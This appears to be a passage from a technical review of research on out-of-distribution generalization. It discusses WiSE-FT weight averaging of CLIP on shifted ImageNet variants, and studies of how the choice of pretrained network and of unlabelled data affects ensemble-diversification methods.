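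Their main example with pretrained models is WiSE-FT, an existing method that averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The network is CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs and can classify images without fine-tuning. The rightmost column shows the average over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Average of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
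| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 |
| Average of the two | 81.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| Average, with less confident fine-tuning | 81.6 | 58.2 | 64.9 |

The averaged network beats both originals in every column, and it is right on many of the shifted photographs that both originals get wrong, such as the one of the brown dog. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A by 13 points. This may partly explain why SED's 50 members did so well on that dataset, if the sampling left each of them only lightly fine-tuned.

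The method in the bottom row addresses an imbalance between the two networks. The fine-tuned network was 37% accurate on ImageNet-A, but its average confidence there was above 70%, so it outweighed the pretrained one. Lin and colleagues reduced this confidence by blending pairs of training images and their labels and by lowering the target probability for the correct class. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by a constant worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from balance rather than from a better fine-tuned network.

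### The choice of pretrained network

The starting network can matter more than the diversity method. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested two diversity methods, those of Lee and colleagues and those of Pagliardini and colleagues, with various architectures and kinds of pretraining (*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, 2023). Both methods reward disagreement on unlabelled images, so the results don't carry over directly to penalties that use only the training data.

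The experiments used a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird, and Office-Home, where the task is to recognize everyday objects in real photographs after training on product images and clip art. The second-best pretrained network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly. The transformer with the highest ImageNet accuracy did much worse than the best network in every test.

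Training more members didn't make up for a worse pretrained network. With the second-best network, Pagliardini and colleagues' method reached 57.1% accuracy on Waterbirds and 62.6% on Office-Home, whether it trained two, three, four or five models. With more models, the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' method stayed within about 3 points on Waterbirds and fell slightly on Office-Home, and 64 models did worse than a few.

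Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose two test images both show birds. Asked whether each image shows a bird, one model answers "no" to both, another answers "yes" and "no", and a third answers "no" and "yes". Any two of them agree on at most one image, so the set is diverse, but none is right more than half the time. For *n* images, there can be 2*n* − 1 such models. In practice, models do better because training favours some solutions over others, and the architecture and pretraining determine which.

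The choice of unlabelled images matters just as much. Pagliardini and colleagues' method trains the second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image, so it works best when the shortcut predicts the wrong label for all of them. Lee and colleagues' method makes the two models' predictions independent, so it works best when the shortcut is right for half of the images. On images that combine a digit with a photograph, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the proportion of unlabelled images on which the shortcut was right did not suit the method.

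Changing the unlabelled images can reverse which architecture performs better. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from CIFAR-10 in which two shortcuts matched the label on all the training images. A fully connected network tended to learn one of them and a ResNet-18 the other. They trained both networks with Pagliardini and colleagues' method. When the unlabelled images contradicted the fully connected network's shortcut, that network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet-18 56.7%. When the images contradicted the ResNet-18's shortcut instead, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 77.0%.
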